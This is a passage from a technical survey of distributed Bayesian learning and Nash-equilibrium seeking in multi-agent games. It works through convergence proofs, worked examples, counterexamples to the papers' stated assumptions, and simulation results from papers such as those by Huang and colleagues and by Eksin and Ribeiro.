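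Huang and colleagues' main reason for tempering is that it makes agreement easy to prove, but they add that tempered beliefs are more robust when the agents' model of the costs is wrong. *Distributed Fractional Bayesian Learning for Adaptive Optimization* (2024) uses the same combination of tempered updates and averaged log-beliefs for agents who share one objective, and replaces the best response with a gradient descent step.

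### Evidence that depends on play

In the running game, the cost of mismatching the others is the same in both states, so only the rest of the cost carries evidence. For agents 2 and 3, the cost in state 1 minus the cost in state 0 is

½(*x* − 1)² − ½*x*² = ½ − *x*.

For agent 1, the extra cost raises this to 1½ − *x*. If an agent's two possible costs differ by *d* and the Laplace noise has scale *b*, the KL divergence is *d*/*b* + e^(−*d*/*b*) − 1, with *d* taken as positive. How much an agent learns in a round therefore depends on its own action:

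| Everyone plays | KL divergence, agent 1 | KL divergence, agents 2 and 3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.050 | 0.368 | 0.929 |
| 0.5 | 1.135 | 0 | 0.378 |
| 0.75 | 0.723 | 0.107 | 0.312 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

At the equilibrium for state 1, where everyone plays 1, each agent learns slightly more from a single cost than from a 70% reading. When everyone plays 0.5, agents 2 and 3 learn nothing. Without agent 1's extra cost, agent 1 would learn nothing either, and agents who share a belief of 0.5 would keep it and never find out the state.

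The proofs for ordinary social learning rely on the law of large numbers, which in its usual form applies to signals drawn from the same distribution every round. Here the distribution changes whenever the actions change. The problem is also circular, because the quality of the evidence depends on the actions, and the actions depend on beliefs formed from that evidence.

### The proof, step by step

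Huang and colleagues avoid the circularity by first showing that beliefs converge whatever the agents play. They then show that play converges given those beliefs, and finally that the beliefs are true.

The analysis starts with the ratio of each agent's belief in one false state to its belief in the true state. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the likelihood of the agent's cost in the false state divided by its likelihood in the true one. Under the true state, this multiplier averages exactly 1, whatever actions the agents take. Tempering lowers that average. For example, if a reading is correct 70% of the time, raising the likelihoods to the power ½ lowers it to 0.917.

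Combining beliefs does not raise the average ratio either. The log-linear rule gives each agent the weighted geometric mean of its neighbours' ratios, which is never above their weighted arithmetic mean. Because the columns of the weight matrix sum to one, these arithmetic means have the same average across agents as the original ratios. The average ratio is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value next round is never above its current value. A nonnegative supermartingale converges with probability one to a finite limit. This limit can be positive, so the agents may not rule out the false state. But because the limit is finite, their final belief in the true state is above zero.

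The next step shows that the agents agree. Each agent's log-odds are a sum of all the evidence anyone has ever received, scaled by the step size at the time and by how much of it has reached that agent. Repeated averaging spreads each piece of evidence evenly, and the unevenness shrinks geometrically. Only recent evidence is still unevenly spread, and it enters with a small step. If one cost can shift the log-odds by at most *L*, the gap between any agent and the average is at most

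*N* × *L* × (a sum of recent step sizes, with geometrically falling weights),

where *N* is the number of agents. This goes to zero when the steps do. At full strength the gap would persist, as it does on the line where agent 1's log-odds stay 0.68 above agent 2's for ever.

If all the ratios are nearly equal, each is close to their average, which has already been shown to converge. All agents therefore reach the same limit, the shared limit belief.

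The third step concerns play. Let μ be the shared limit belief. Each agent moves by α times the gap between its current action and its best response under its own belief. Because that belief approaches μ and best responses change continuously with beliefs, the move is eventually almost what it would be under μ. With small steps, play then follows a smooth curve along which every agent moves towards its best response to the others. Time along the curve is the running total of the step sizes, which grows without limit, so play can reach wherever the curve leads. Huang and colleagues assume that the curve leads to the equilibrium for μ, so play converges to that equilibrium.

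Only now do they ask whether μ is true. Since play settles, the distribution of each agent's cost settles as well. They compare the evidence that each cost actually brings with the evidence it would have brought, given the same luck, if the agents had been at their final actions all along. The difference vanishes, and the law of large numbers applies to the imaginary evidence because its distribution never changes. A result on weighted averages, Toeplitz's lemma, then extends the conclusion to evidence scaled by shrinking steps:

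log-odds on the truth ÷ sum of the steps so far → average KL divergence across agents, at the final actions.

If that average is positive for every false state, the log-odds grow without limit and μ puts all its probability on the true state. The equilibrium for μ is then the Nash equilibrium of the true game.

The last conclusion has a shorter proof if, as Huang and colleagues assume, some agent can tell each false state from the truth at every strategy profile. That agent's KL divergence varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of profiles, so it has a minimum above zero. In the running game with the extra cost, the average across agents is lowest, at 0.123, when agent 1 plays 1 and the others play 0.5. Every round therefore adds at least 0.123α to the group's average log-odds in expectation. The random part of each round's change is also scaled by α, and because the squares of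 the steps have a finite sum, the random parts add up to a finite amount, while the expected gains add up to infinity. The agents therefore learn the state even if play never settles, and the longer argument through the final actions is needed only to find the exact speed of learning.

### What each assumption is for

| Assumption | What it supports |
|---|---|
| One cost can shift log-odds only by a limited amount, and cost distributions change continuously with actions | Agreement, and the step from settled play to settled evidence |
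| For each false state, one agent's costs distinguish it from the truth at every strategy profile | The truth of the shared limit belief |
| Connected two-way network, doubly stochastic weights | Convergence of the average ratio, and agreement |
| Steps below one that never increase, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares | Agreement, convergence of play, and the speed formula |
| Costs continuous in all actions and strictly convex in the agent's own | A single best response that changes continuously with beliefs |
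| Under a fixed shared belief, small moves towards best responses reach the equilibrium | Convergence of play |
| Everyone starts with equal probabilities for all states | No agent rules out the truth at the start |
| Everyone sees all strategies | Interpreting costs and computing best responses |

Laplace noise satisfies the first condition. In the running game the two possible costs differ by at most 1.5, so a single observed cost can shift the log-odds by at most 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3. With normally distributed noise, an extreme enough cost could shift them by any amount.

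The network condition need not require equal influence, because the average ratio weighted by influence is still a supermartingale when agents have unequal influence weights. However, connectedness alone does not guarantee agreement. If an agent need not count as its own neighbour, the condition as written allows two agents to each put all their weight on the other. They then swap beliefs every round, so any gap between them persists. Putting some weight on one's own belief prevents this, as it does in the game of averaging actions.

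The last condition in the table is demanding. Agent 1 is not linked to agent 3, but it needs to see agent 3's action to compute its best response. It also needs this information to interpret its own cost, because a high cost may mean that the state is unfavourable or only that agent 3 has moved away. Agents who see only their neighbours' actions have to estimate the others.

Strict convexity also excludes many familiar games. Huang and colleagues mention robots covering targets as an example of decisions under uncertainty, but a robot's choice among five targets is discrete. If robots randomise, the choice becomes continuous, and the expected cost is linear in the probabilities, so it is convex but not strictly convex. A tiny change in belief can then make the best response jump from one target to another.

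### Strict convexity does not make the equilibrium unique

Strict convexity in an agent's own action does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, although Huang and colleagues state that it does. Suppose two agents choose numbers between 0 and 1 and each has cost (*x*₁ − *x*₂)². Each agent's cost is strictly convex in its own action, but every common action is an equilibrium, as in the dialect game.

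The algorithm still converges in this game. Each agent moves towards the other by the same amount, so the sum of their actions stays the same. Agents starting at 0.2 and 0.8 both end at 0.5, and agents starting at 0 and 0.4 both end at 0.2. Two groups with identical beliefs can therefore settle on different equilibria if their starting actions differ, so the claim that the belief determines where play ends up fails in this game.

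Uniqueness must therefore be a separate assumption. One sufficient condition is that the game mapping is strongly monotone, which holds in the running game but not in the matching game.

Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, study a related process in which a central platform updates beliefs. They allow a game to have several equilibria, but only if each is at least a minimum distance from the others and the strategy update near each one has a single value. The matching game doesn't meet these conditions either, since its equilibria form an unbroken line. Agents who move along that line are not pulled back, so small disturbances from changing beliefs can add up.

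The proof that play converges has a smaller gap of the same kind. It uses a theorem that requires best responses to be Lipschitz, meaning that they change at most in proportion to changes in the others' actions, but strict convexity only makes them continuous. For example, if an agent's cost is ¼*x*⁴ − *mx*, where *x* is its own action and *m* is the other agent's, its best response is the cube root of *m*, which changes infinitely fast at zero. The running game doesn't have this problem because its best responses are weighted averages.

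### When best responses settle

Even with a unique equilibrium, agents who keep moving towards their best responses may never reach it. Consider three agents in a ring who choose numbers between −1 and 1. Each pays

½(*x* + 3 × next agent's action)²,

so it wants to do the opposite of the next agent, three times as strongly, as far as the limits allow. If agent 1's action were positive in equilibrium, agent 3, who watches agent 1, would choose a negative one. Agent 2, who watches agent 3, would then choose a positive one, and agent 1, who watches agent 2, a negative one, which is a contradiction. A negative action leads to the same problem, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to play zero.

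Unless all three start at the same number, play moves away from this equilibrium. Near zero, play spirals outwards, and its distance from zero grows by about 65% each time the sum of the steps increases by one. It then circles within the limits for ever. The game has strictly convex costs, unique and Lipschitz best responses, and a unique equilibrium. It violates only the assumption about convergence under a fixed belief.

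If each agent in the ring also had the state subtracted from its payoff, the shorter argument would prove that they all learn the state, but they would still never reach the equilibrium.

Huang and colleagues name two classes of games for which the assumption holds: potential games, such as the stag hunt, and dominance-solvable games, in which repeatedly deleting strategies that are never worth playing leaves only one profile. For partial moves towards the best response, Wu and colleagues add zero-sum games in which each player's payoff is concave in its own action and convex in the opponent's, and supermodular games, in which an agent's reason to raise its action grows when others raise theirs.

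Whether play converges can depend on how agents move. When agents take turns and move all the way to their best response, Wu and colleagues list only potential games as convergent. When all agents do this at once, the list has two-player Cournot games, in which firms choose how much to produce, and games that are both dominance-solvable and supermodular. In the matching game, two agents who start at 0 and 1 and both move all the way at once swap places forever, but small steps prevent this.

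The running game belongs to three of these classes. It is a potential game because agent 1's action affects agent 2's incentives exactly as agent 2's affects agent 1's. It is supermodular because agents want to match. It is dominance-solvable because each best response moves half as far as the others' average, so each round of deletion halves the range of remaining actions.

When costs are quadratic and each agent chooses one number, the equilibrium is unique and small moves towards best responses always reach it, provided the game mapping is strongly monotone and the limits on actions never bind. In the ring, this would hold if the 3 were replaced by any positive number below 2.

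### Shrinking steps and the speed of learning

By the speed formula, the log-odds on the truth grow like the average KL divergence at the final actions times the sum of the steps. In the running game with state 1 true, that is 0.368 times the sum. Huang and colleagues allow any steps whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. Steps of the form (*t* + 1)^(−*c*) meet both conditions when ½ < *c* ≤ 1.

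The choice within that range matters a lot. The table assumes that in every round the agents are already at the equilibrium and chance has its average effect. The last two rows use fixed steps for comparison, which violate the theorem's conditions.

| Step size in round *t* | Sum over 10,000 rounds | Odds on the truth after 10,000 rounds | Rounds needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 8.8 | about 25 to 1 | about 220 million |
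| (*t* + 1)^(−0.6) | 97 | about 3 × 10¹⁵ to 1 | about 220 |
| 0.1 every round | 1,000 | about 10¹⁶⁰ to 1 | about 190 |
| 1 every round (Bayes' rule at full strength) | 10,000 | about 10¹⁵⁹⁸ to 1 | about 19 |

With a fixed step, each round multiplies the doubt by the same factor on average, so the doubt shrinks exponentially. With steps of 1/(*t* + 1), the sum of the steps grows like the logarithm of time and the odds grow like *t*^0.368, so the odds double each time the number of rounds grows by a factor of about 6.6. When the steps shrink with exponent 0.6 instead of 1, the doubt falls more slowly than exponentially but faster than any power of *t*.

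Learning is a little slower than the table shows, because the evidence is weaker while the agents' actions are still converging. If the agents start at 0.5 and have average luck, steps of 1/(*t* + 1) give odds of about 18 to 1 after 10,000 rounds, instead of 25 to 1. Their shared belief is then about 0.95 and their actions about 0.89. The actions lag because the same small steps slow them down and because each agent waits for the others to move. Luck typically shifts the log-odds by 0.3 to 0.4 in either direction, mostly in the first few rounds.

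Slow learning also limits how agents can choose their actions. Eksin and Ribeiro's version of fictitious play, in which agents respond to the average of past play, needs beliefs to settle faster than log *t* ÷ *t*. Huang and colleagues point out that, with suitable steps, agents could use such a scheme instead of best responses. In the running game, beliefs settle fast enough with steps of exponent 0.6 but not with steps of 1/(*t* + 1).

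In a game where the costs reveal the state at every profile, the belief steps don't need to shrink, because the shorter argument works with a fixed step. The gaps between the agents' log-odds then don't vanish, but they stay bounded while the log-odds themselves grow in proportion to time, so every agent becomes sure of the truth exponentially fast. Small steps are still useful for play, where they prevent agents from overshooting. The algorithm uses one sequence of steps for both beliefs and actions, which keeps the proof simple but makes the belief steps shrink as fast as the action steps. A variant could use two sequences, with larger steps for beliefs. Small belief steps are easiest to justify when the agents may have the wrong model of their costs, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that everyone's likelihoods are correct.

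### With a central platform

Huang and colleagues set out to decentralise the process in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies* (2020). In the version by Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (2021), a public information system, such as a navigation app, observes every player's strategy and payoff. It makes a full Bayesian update and broadcasts a single belief to all players, who then move all or part of the way to a best response. The system can update its belief less often than the players change their strategies.

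The proof is shorter with a single belief because it doesn't need to show that different beliefs come to agree. The ratio of the platform's belief in a false state to its belief in the true one has the same expected value every round, so it converges without any averaging or tempering. Wu and colleagues show that play converges by comparing it with imaginary play that is identical up to some round and then uses the platform's final belief. The imaginary play reaches an equilibrium by assumption, and the two get ever closer as the switch happens later.

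The platform also learns faster. At the equilibrium for state 1 in the running game, it observes three costs a round, which add 3 × 0.368 ≈ 1.10 to its log-odds if the noise is independent. It needs about seven rounds to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. Agents on the line who used fixed steps of full strength would need 19, because averaging divides the evidence among them. The platform can also use evidence that no single agent has, such as whether the two coins match in the earlier example.

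If a payoff occurs that is impossible in a false state, the platform's belief in that state drops to zero and stays there. Huang and colleagues exclude such payoffs by limiting how much evidence one cost can provide.

The drawback is that somebody must collect everything. In the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, agents share less because they don't reveal their costs, but they still have to see all the actions.

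The two approaches also make different assumptions about what play reveals. Wu and colleagues do not require the payoffs to distinguish the states at every strategy profile. They prove that the process ends at a belief and an equilibrium for that belief, and that every state the belief still allows predicts the payoffs the equilibrium actually produces. The final belief is guaranteed to be the true one if, for every other belief, the payoffs at each of its equilibria contradict at least one state that the belief allows.

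This condition is weaker because it concerns only equilibria. In one of their examples, two players each invest *q* between 0 and 1. Each unit invested returns the state (0, 1 or 2) plus the total investment plus noise, and investing *q* costs 3*q*². The platform sees the return per unit, which distinguishes the states however much the players invest, so it always learns the true state, which is 1, and both players end up investing 1/3.

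Suppose that each player sees only its own payoff, as in the algorithm of Huang and colleagues. A player who invests nothing gets zero in every state. When neither invests, neither learns anything, so the requirement that payoffs distinguish the states at every profile fails. But players who start with equal probabilities for the three states would not stay there, because each player's best response to the other investing nothing is to invest 1/4.

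The proof by Huang and colleagues could use the weaker condition almost unchanged. Their speed formula depends only on the average KL divergence at the final actions, which are an equilibrium for the shared limit belief. Suppose that equilibrium distinguished the truth from a false state that still has positive probability under the belief. The log-odds against the false state would then grow without limit, so its probability would have to be zero, a contradiction. The shorter argument does not work under the weaker condition. Some action profiles may reveal nothing, so the agents' evidence has no guaranteed minimum, and the proof has to show where play settles before it can show that the belief is true.

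## Estimating the play of agents one cannot observe

In the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, every agent sees every action. Agents who see only their neighbours' actions can learn about the rest by passing on what they know about each other. If they choose among a few options, they can count how often each agent has picked each one and forward the counts. If their actions are numbers, they can keep running estimates of each other's actions and correct those estimates against their neighbours'.

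### Distributed fictitious play

In fictitious play, an agent assumes that every other agent draws its action from a fixed distribution. It takes the frequencies of past actions as its estimate of that distribution and plays a best response. Eksin and Ribeiro adapt this to agents who don't know the state and see only their neighbours. In round *t*, each agent does the following:

1. It updates its belief about the state, using any process that leads the agents to a shared limit belief.
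2. It plays the best response to that belief and to its estimates of the others' frequencies.
3. It sees its neighbours' actions and updates their frequencies exactly. An action's frequency moves a fraction 1/*t* of the way towards 1 if the neighbour just played it and towards 0 if not.
4. For everyone else, it averages its neighbours' latest estimates.

On the line, agent 2 knows agent 3's frequencies exactly, and agent 1 learns them one round late. Suppose agent 3 has played some action in 60 of 100 rounds and now plays it again. The true frequency rises to 0.604, while agent 1's estimate is still 0.600. The delay matters less over time because each new action changes the frequencies less as the record grows. On any strongly connected network, the errors in the estimates shrink at least as fast as (log *t*)/*t* if all agents start with the same estimates.

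Eksin and Ribeiro also give a simpler version for symmetric games, where swapping two players changes nothing but their names. Agents forward nothing, and each one records the average frequencies among its neighbours and assumes that everybody else plays the same way. The paper states that play then reaches an equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy, but the rule as written does not guarantee this.

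Suppose eight agents each get a point for every other agent who plays the same action, plus 0.1 for matching the state. Five form one tight cluster and three form another, joined by a single link. All start by expecting the others to play 0 and 1 equally often, but the five lean towards state 1 and the three towards state 0. In the first round, the five play 1 and the three play 0. From then on, each agent sees mostly its own cluster, concludes that nearly everyone agrees with it, and never changes. Each of the three matches only two others and would match five by switching. The proof requires estimates to approach the frequencies in the whole population, and here they never do. Forwarding estimates solves this. The running game doesn't need the fix, because agents who hold the same belief *p* and respond only to their neighbours' average can settle only at *p*.

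### Why the speed of agreement matters

Eksin and Ribeiro prove that, in the version with forwarding, the frequencies of play approach the set of Nash equilibria in any potential game. Their result holds if the network is strongly connected and beliefs about the state approach their shared limit at least as fast as log *t* ÷ *t*.

The proof tracks the potential at the current frequencies. In round *t*, each agent's frequencies move a fraction 1/*t* of the way towards its chosen action. If all agents responded to the true frequencies and the shared belief, the potential would rise by 1/*t* times their total gain from best responding, apart from a correction of order 1/*t*². The sum of 1/*t* is infinite and the potential is bounded, so the gains can't stay large, and when no agent can gain much, play is close to an equilibrium.

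Mistakes about the state or about others' play can cancel part of this rise. Errors of size *e* in round *t* reduce it by at most an amount proportional to *e*/*t*. If *e* = log *t* ÷ *t*, the total reduction is finite, since the sum of log *t* ÷ *t*² is about 0.94. If the errors shrink only like 1/log *t*, the sum of these bounds is infinite, so the mistakes could offset the gains forever, and this argument would not prove convergence even if play did converge.

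The theorem therefore requires faster convergence than its proof does. With steps of 1/(*t* + 1), beliefs in the previous section's algorithm approach the truth at a rate of *t*^(−0.368), which is too slow to meet the theorem's condition. But the sum of *t*^(−1.368) is finite, so the proof would still work.

The theorem concerns frequencies, which can match an equilibrium even when the actions do not. Suppose two robots each want to be alone on one of two equally good targets. Both expect the other to go to target 1, so both go to target 2. Having seen each other there, both go to target 1. If they break ties in favour of target 1, they keep switching together and collide in every round. Each ends up visiting each target half the time, as in the equilibrium where both choose at random, but in that equilibrium they would collide only half the time.

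### What the robots did

Eksin and Ribeiro simulated their fifty robots with the simpler version. The robots chose directions in increments of 5 degrees, and the true target direction was 90. Their initial readings averaged 96.1 degrees, and they settled on 95. This took 78 steps on a network that linked nearby robots. Randomly rewiring some of those links, which shortens the paths between distant robots, reduced this to 39.

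They repeated this on fifty networks of each kind. The robots failed to agree within 500 steps on 18 of the local networks and on 5 of the rewired ones. Since the robots forwarded nothing, some of those runs might never have reached agreement, even with more steps.

The researchers used the version with forwarding for the five robots covering five targets, on a star-shaped network. The robots covered every target in all 50 runs and found the best assignment in 40. The worst assignment had a total reward of 4.20, compared with 4.25 for the best. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test because the robots start from different places and value the targets differently, so the game is not exactly a potential game.

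*Decentralized Fictitious Play in Near-Potential Games with Time-Varying Communication Networks* (Aydın, Arefizadeh and Eksin, 2021) extends the theory to such cases. If each agent's incentives are close to those of a potential game, play eventually reaches a region where the potential is at least as high as at the worst approximate equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker because the region can contain profiles that are not equilibria, but it allows for agents who never agree about the state. In the paper's simulation, five robots stopped receiving signals after ten rounds and kept their separate estimates of where the targets were. All 20 runs on a ring network and all 20 on a star network still ended in an equilibrium.

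### Estimating actions that are numbers

Counting doesn't work well when an action can be any number. Control engineers instead give each agent an estimate of the others' current actions, which is the usual approach to partial-decision information. Sometimes each agent needs to estimate only one number. For example, firms that sell in the same market care about total sales, whoever makes them. Such games are called aggregative, and the game in the running example is one of them.

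In Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2016), in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*, agent *i* has an action *x*ᵢ and an estimate *v*ᵢ of the average action, which starts at its own action. In each round, it updates both:

mixed estimate = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α × (slope of agent *i*'s cost, computed from *x*ᵢ and the mixed estimate)

new *v*ᵢ = mixed estimate + (new *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)

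If the new action falls outside the allowed range, the agent takes the nearest allowed one. The last line adds the change in the agent's own action to its estimate, so that this change can spread to other agents.

Suppose that all three agents on the line are sure of state 1, use the doubly stochastic weights, and start at 0, 0.3 and 0.6. With α = 0.2, the first round goes like this:

| | Mixed estimate of the average | Implied average of the other two | True average of the other two | New action | New estimate |
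|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Agent 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Agent 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Agents 1 and 3 are badly wrong about the others, but the errors cancel. The new estimates and the new actions both average 0.44. This holds in every round because the columns of the weight matrix sum to one.

With the line's other weight matrix, the agents would track an average that counts agent 2 twice. If agent 2 were sure of state 1, the others were sure of state 0, and nobody revised their beliefs, the agents would settle at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 instead of the true equilibrium of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

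Koshal and colleagues prove that play converges to the unique equilibrium under these conditions:

- The links used in any *Q* consecutive rounds together connect the network, for some fixed *Q*. The network may be disconnected in every single round.
- The weights are doubly stochastic, and those in use never fall below some positive minimum.
- The game mapping is strictly monotone, which is weaker than strongly monotone because the slopes need not change by any minimum proportion. This still excludes the dialect game.
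- Each agent's cost is convex in its own action, its slope changes at most in proportion to the average, and the set of allowed actions is closed and bounded.
- The steps never increase, have an infinite sum, and have squares with a finite sum.

The proof has the same structure as the one for fictitious play. Each round brings the actions closer to the equilibrium by an amount proportional to α, but estimation errors undo part of this progress. Because the actions move by at most a multiple of α per round, the errors soon shrink in line with α. The total loss from these errors is therefore of the order of the sum of α² over all rounds, which is finite.

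Koshal and colleagues also have a version without a common clock, in which one agent at a time wakes at random and contacts a neighbour. The two average their estimates, and each takes a step.

### When costs depend on particular agents

If payoffs depend on who does what, agents need a separate estimate for each other player. In *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking by A Consensus Based Approach* (Ye and Hu, 2016), each estimate moves continuously towards the neighbours' estimates of the same player, and towards the player's real action if the agent is linked to that player. Each agent also changes its own action in the direction that would raise its payoff if its estimates were correct. In one example, five buildings choose how much energy to use, and the price rises with total use. Their preferred amounts are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 units. The choices start at −10 and converge to the equilibrium,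 which is about 2.0, 6.8, 11.5, 16.3 and 21.1.

Ye and Hu assume a connected network with two-way links and, for their broadest result, a strongly monotone game. They also require actions to change slowly enough compared with the estimates.

The ring game of the previous section, in which each agent wants to do the opposite of the next, shows why. With 1.8 in place of the 3, the game is strongly monotone. Suppose the agents communicate along the line, so that agent 3 has to estimate agent 1's action from what agent 2 passes on. If this estimate approaches agent 1's actual action at a rate of 1 per unit of time and all agents approach their best responses at a rate of 0.1, play settles at zero. If they approach their best responses at a rate of 1, play spirals outwards by about 10% per unit of time, because agent 3 is always responding to an earlier action of agent 1.

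An agent does not need to estimate the actions of players who don't affect it. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel (2017) let players exchange only the estimates they need in *A Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Graphical Games*, and prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium with diminishing step sizes.

Recent work keeps the estimates and changes the rest of the algorithm. In *On the Convergence of Discrete-Time Primal-Dual Algorithm for Distributed GNE Seeking* (2026), players share constraints, such as a limit on total use, and each also keeps a variable that acts like a price for the constraint. *Random Reshuffling-Based Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) requires the slopes to behave well both at real action profiles and when agents compute them from slightly inconsistent estimates. Small steps keep the estimates within the region where this holds. *Distributed Omniscient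 Observers for Multi-Agent Systems* lets engineers design the estimating and equilibrium-seeking parts separately and replace one without redoing the other.

In all these schemes, agents have to agree on what everyone is doing, but they don't have to do the same thing. *Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that each player keeps a list of its own real decision and its estimates of the others' decisions, so if all the lists are identical, every estimate is correct.

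### Links that fail at random

Koshal and colleagues allow links to come and go, but each has to return within a fixed time, which is not guaranteed for radio links. *Decentralized Inertial Best-Response with Voluntary and Limited Communication in Random Communication Networks* (Aydın and Eksin, 2021) studies fictitious play in which any agent can try to reach any other, but each attempt may fail.

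The agents have inertia, meaning that in each round an agent repeats its last action with some probability instead of best-responding. This breaks the deadlock between the two colliding robots, because sooner or later one moves while the other stays. The only requirement on communication is that if an agent keeps repeating an action, the others have some chance of finding out. Play then reaches an equilibrium with probability one and stays there. The result covers weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of one-agent best responses leads from any profile to an equilibrium where no agent randomises. Each agent must also have only one best action at every such equilibrium.

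The proof shows that from any profile, play has a positive chance of following such a sequence to its end. The lower bound on that chance is tiny because the sequence could visit every profile, and 20 agents with 20 targets have about 10²⁶ profiles. Only simulations can show how long convergence takes in practice.

Aydın and Eksin also reduce the number of messages. An agent sends a message only if its play has started to settle and it thinks the recipient's information is out of date. The message contains only the sender's most frequent action and that action's frequency. In tests with 20 agents, 20 targets and a 60% chance that a message arrives, two versions of this rule used 44% and 46% of the links on average. They converged about as fast as agents who tried every link in every round. Letting agents send more readily reduced the total number of messages, because early messages settled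 who would take which target.

### Choosing the best equilibrium

These methods find some equilibrium and require agents to know their own payoff functions. Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, aim for the equilibrium with the highest welfare, measured for example by the sum of payoffs. Their agents know nothing about the game and see only the payoffs they receive.

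Time is divided into long phases. At the start of a phase, each agent picks an action at random and mostly sticks to it, occasionally trying the others to compare average payoffs. If another action does clearly better, the agent reports that it is discontent. Otherwise it reports that it is content with probability

ξ^(highest possible payoff − own payoff),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1. The agents report independently, so the chance that all are content is ξ raised to the total shortfall. It is highest for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Each agent counts how often all the agents were content while it was playing each of its actions, and finally commits to the action with the highest count.

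Their test game has seven agents with three actions each, which makes 2,187 profiles. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is 0.35 when welfare is the sum of payoffs. In a million phases, each profile comes up about 457 times. If the limit on each payoff is 1, an equilibrium with a total payoff of 5 is 2 below the limit of 7, so all agents are content in about 56 of those 457 phases. With a total payoff of 4, they are content in about 20.

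An agent sees only its own action, so it adds up the counts of all equilibria in which it plays that action. The combined count of several inferior equilibria could then exceed the count of the best one. The theorem rules this out by requiring ξ to be small enough. With three equilibria and ξ = 0.35, the best equilibrium's total payoff must exceed the next best's by more than 1.05.

On a network with unreliable links, agents can't collect everyone's reports at once, so each one sends its neighbours a table of who was content in each of the last *m* phases, leaving gaps where it doesn't know. An agent merges the tables it receives, accepting an entry only if the tables don't contradict each other. It checks each phase *m* times as more reports come in, and counts the phase if, in at least half of those checks, everyone it had heard from was content.

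Kiremitci and Sayin prove that the total welfare loss over *T* rounds is at most of order log *T*, plus a term proportional to *T* because agents occasionally try other actions. The theorem assumes that every pair of agents has the same chance of being linked in each phase, and that phases are long enough to measure payoffs exactly.

The proof also assumes that an agent counts only phases in which it learns that all agents were content, but the rule as written is looser. If *m* is 5, an agent four links from the only discontent agent receives the report of discontent in time for only the last two of the five checks, so it still counts the phase.

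In the tests, the network had a fixed set of links, with the most distant agents three or four links apart, and each link failed in 10% of phases. The game had three equilibria, and the profile with the highest welfare was not one of them. Over 50 runs, agents with *m* = 5 did almost as well as agents who could all hear each other. With *m* = 3, which is sometimes too short for a report to cross the network, agents were slower and their results varied more, but they still approached the welfare of the best equilibrium. The theorem does not cover these tests, because some pairs of agents never have a link.

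### What each agent stores, sends and knows

Here *N* is the number of agents and *K* the number of actions each can choose from.

| Scheme | Stores | Sends | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eksin and Ribeiro, with forwarding | A belief about the state and *N* × *K* frequencies | Its action and all the frequencies, every round | Its payoff in every state |
| Aydın and Eksin | Two tables of *N* × *K* frequencies | One action and one frequency, when useful | Its payoff function |
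| Koshal and colleagues | Its action and one estimate | The estimate, every round | The slope of its cost, and *N* |
| Ye and Hu | Its action and *N* estimates | Its action and the estimates, continuously | The slope of its payoff |
| Kiremitci and Sayin | Its last *m* tables of *N* × *m* entries, and a count for each action | One table per phase | The payoffs it receives, and an upper limit on them |

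With 20 agents and 20 targets, Eksin and Ribeiro's robots each send 400 frequencies to every neighbour in every round, while Aydın and Eksin's send one. Kiremitci and Sayin's agents need to know the least about the game, but this makes them slower. The test of equilibrium selection in their paper lasted 250 million rounds.

None of these schemes lets agents learn the state from costs that depend on actions they can't see. Combining one of them with the algorithm of Huang and colleagues would be the natural way to do this. An agent would then interpret each cost using estimated actions, and a wrong estimate would bias its evidence. In the running game with Laplace noise, an error of *e* in the estimated average of the others shifts the log-odds by at most 4*e*, before tempering multiplies the shift by the step size. If the errors shrink in proportion to the step size, the total bias is finite,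 while the genuine evidence grows without limit. The agents should therefore still learn the state, although a full proof would also have to show that play converges.

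## Sharing beliefs about the equilibrium itself

Most of the schemes above require agents to send their neighbours an action or an estimate of someone's action. Competing agents may not want to reveal their actions, and may lie about them. *Sharing Beliefs to Learn Nash Equilibria* (Franci and Fabiani, 2024) therefore treats the equilibrium itself as the unknown state. Each agent holds a belief about which strategy profile is the equilibrium, revises it after seeing its own reward, and exchanges only beliefs with its neighbours.

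The method adapts the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, in which the state is a fact about the world, such as the value of a stock, and all agents see each other's actions. Here the agents themselves determine the state, and nobody sees what the others do.

### Two ways to hold the belief

Every agent knows which strategies the others can choose from, its own payoff in every profile, and how likely each noisy reward is in every profile. It starts by giving all profiles the same probability. Each round has four steps:

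1. All agents play, and each sees only its own reward.
2. For every profile, the agent works out how likely its reward would be if the others played their parts of that profile and it played the strategy it actually chose. It uses these likelihoods in a tempered update.
3. Neighbours exchange the updated beliefs, and each agent combines them by the log-linear rule.
4. Each agent switches to the strategy with the highest expected reward under its new belief.

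Ten agents with three strategies each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategy profiles. Every agent has to store a probability for each profile and send them all to its neighbours in every round. Franci and Fabiani's other algorithm uses a separate belief about each opponent's strategy, which takes only 3 × 9 = 27 numbers. In practice an agent also needs three numbers about itself, so that it can pass on what its neighbours learn about it. On a line, for example, what agent 1 learns about agent 2 can reach agent 3 only through agent 2.

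The smaller belief loses some information. In Franci and Fabiani's example, player 1 chooses the row (T or B), player 2 the column (L or R), and player 3 one of two tables. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3.

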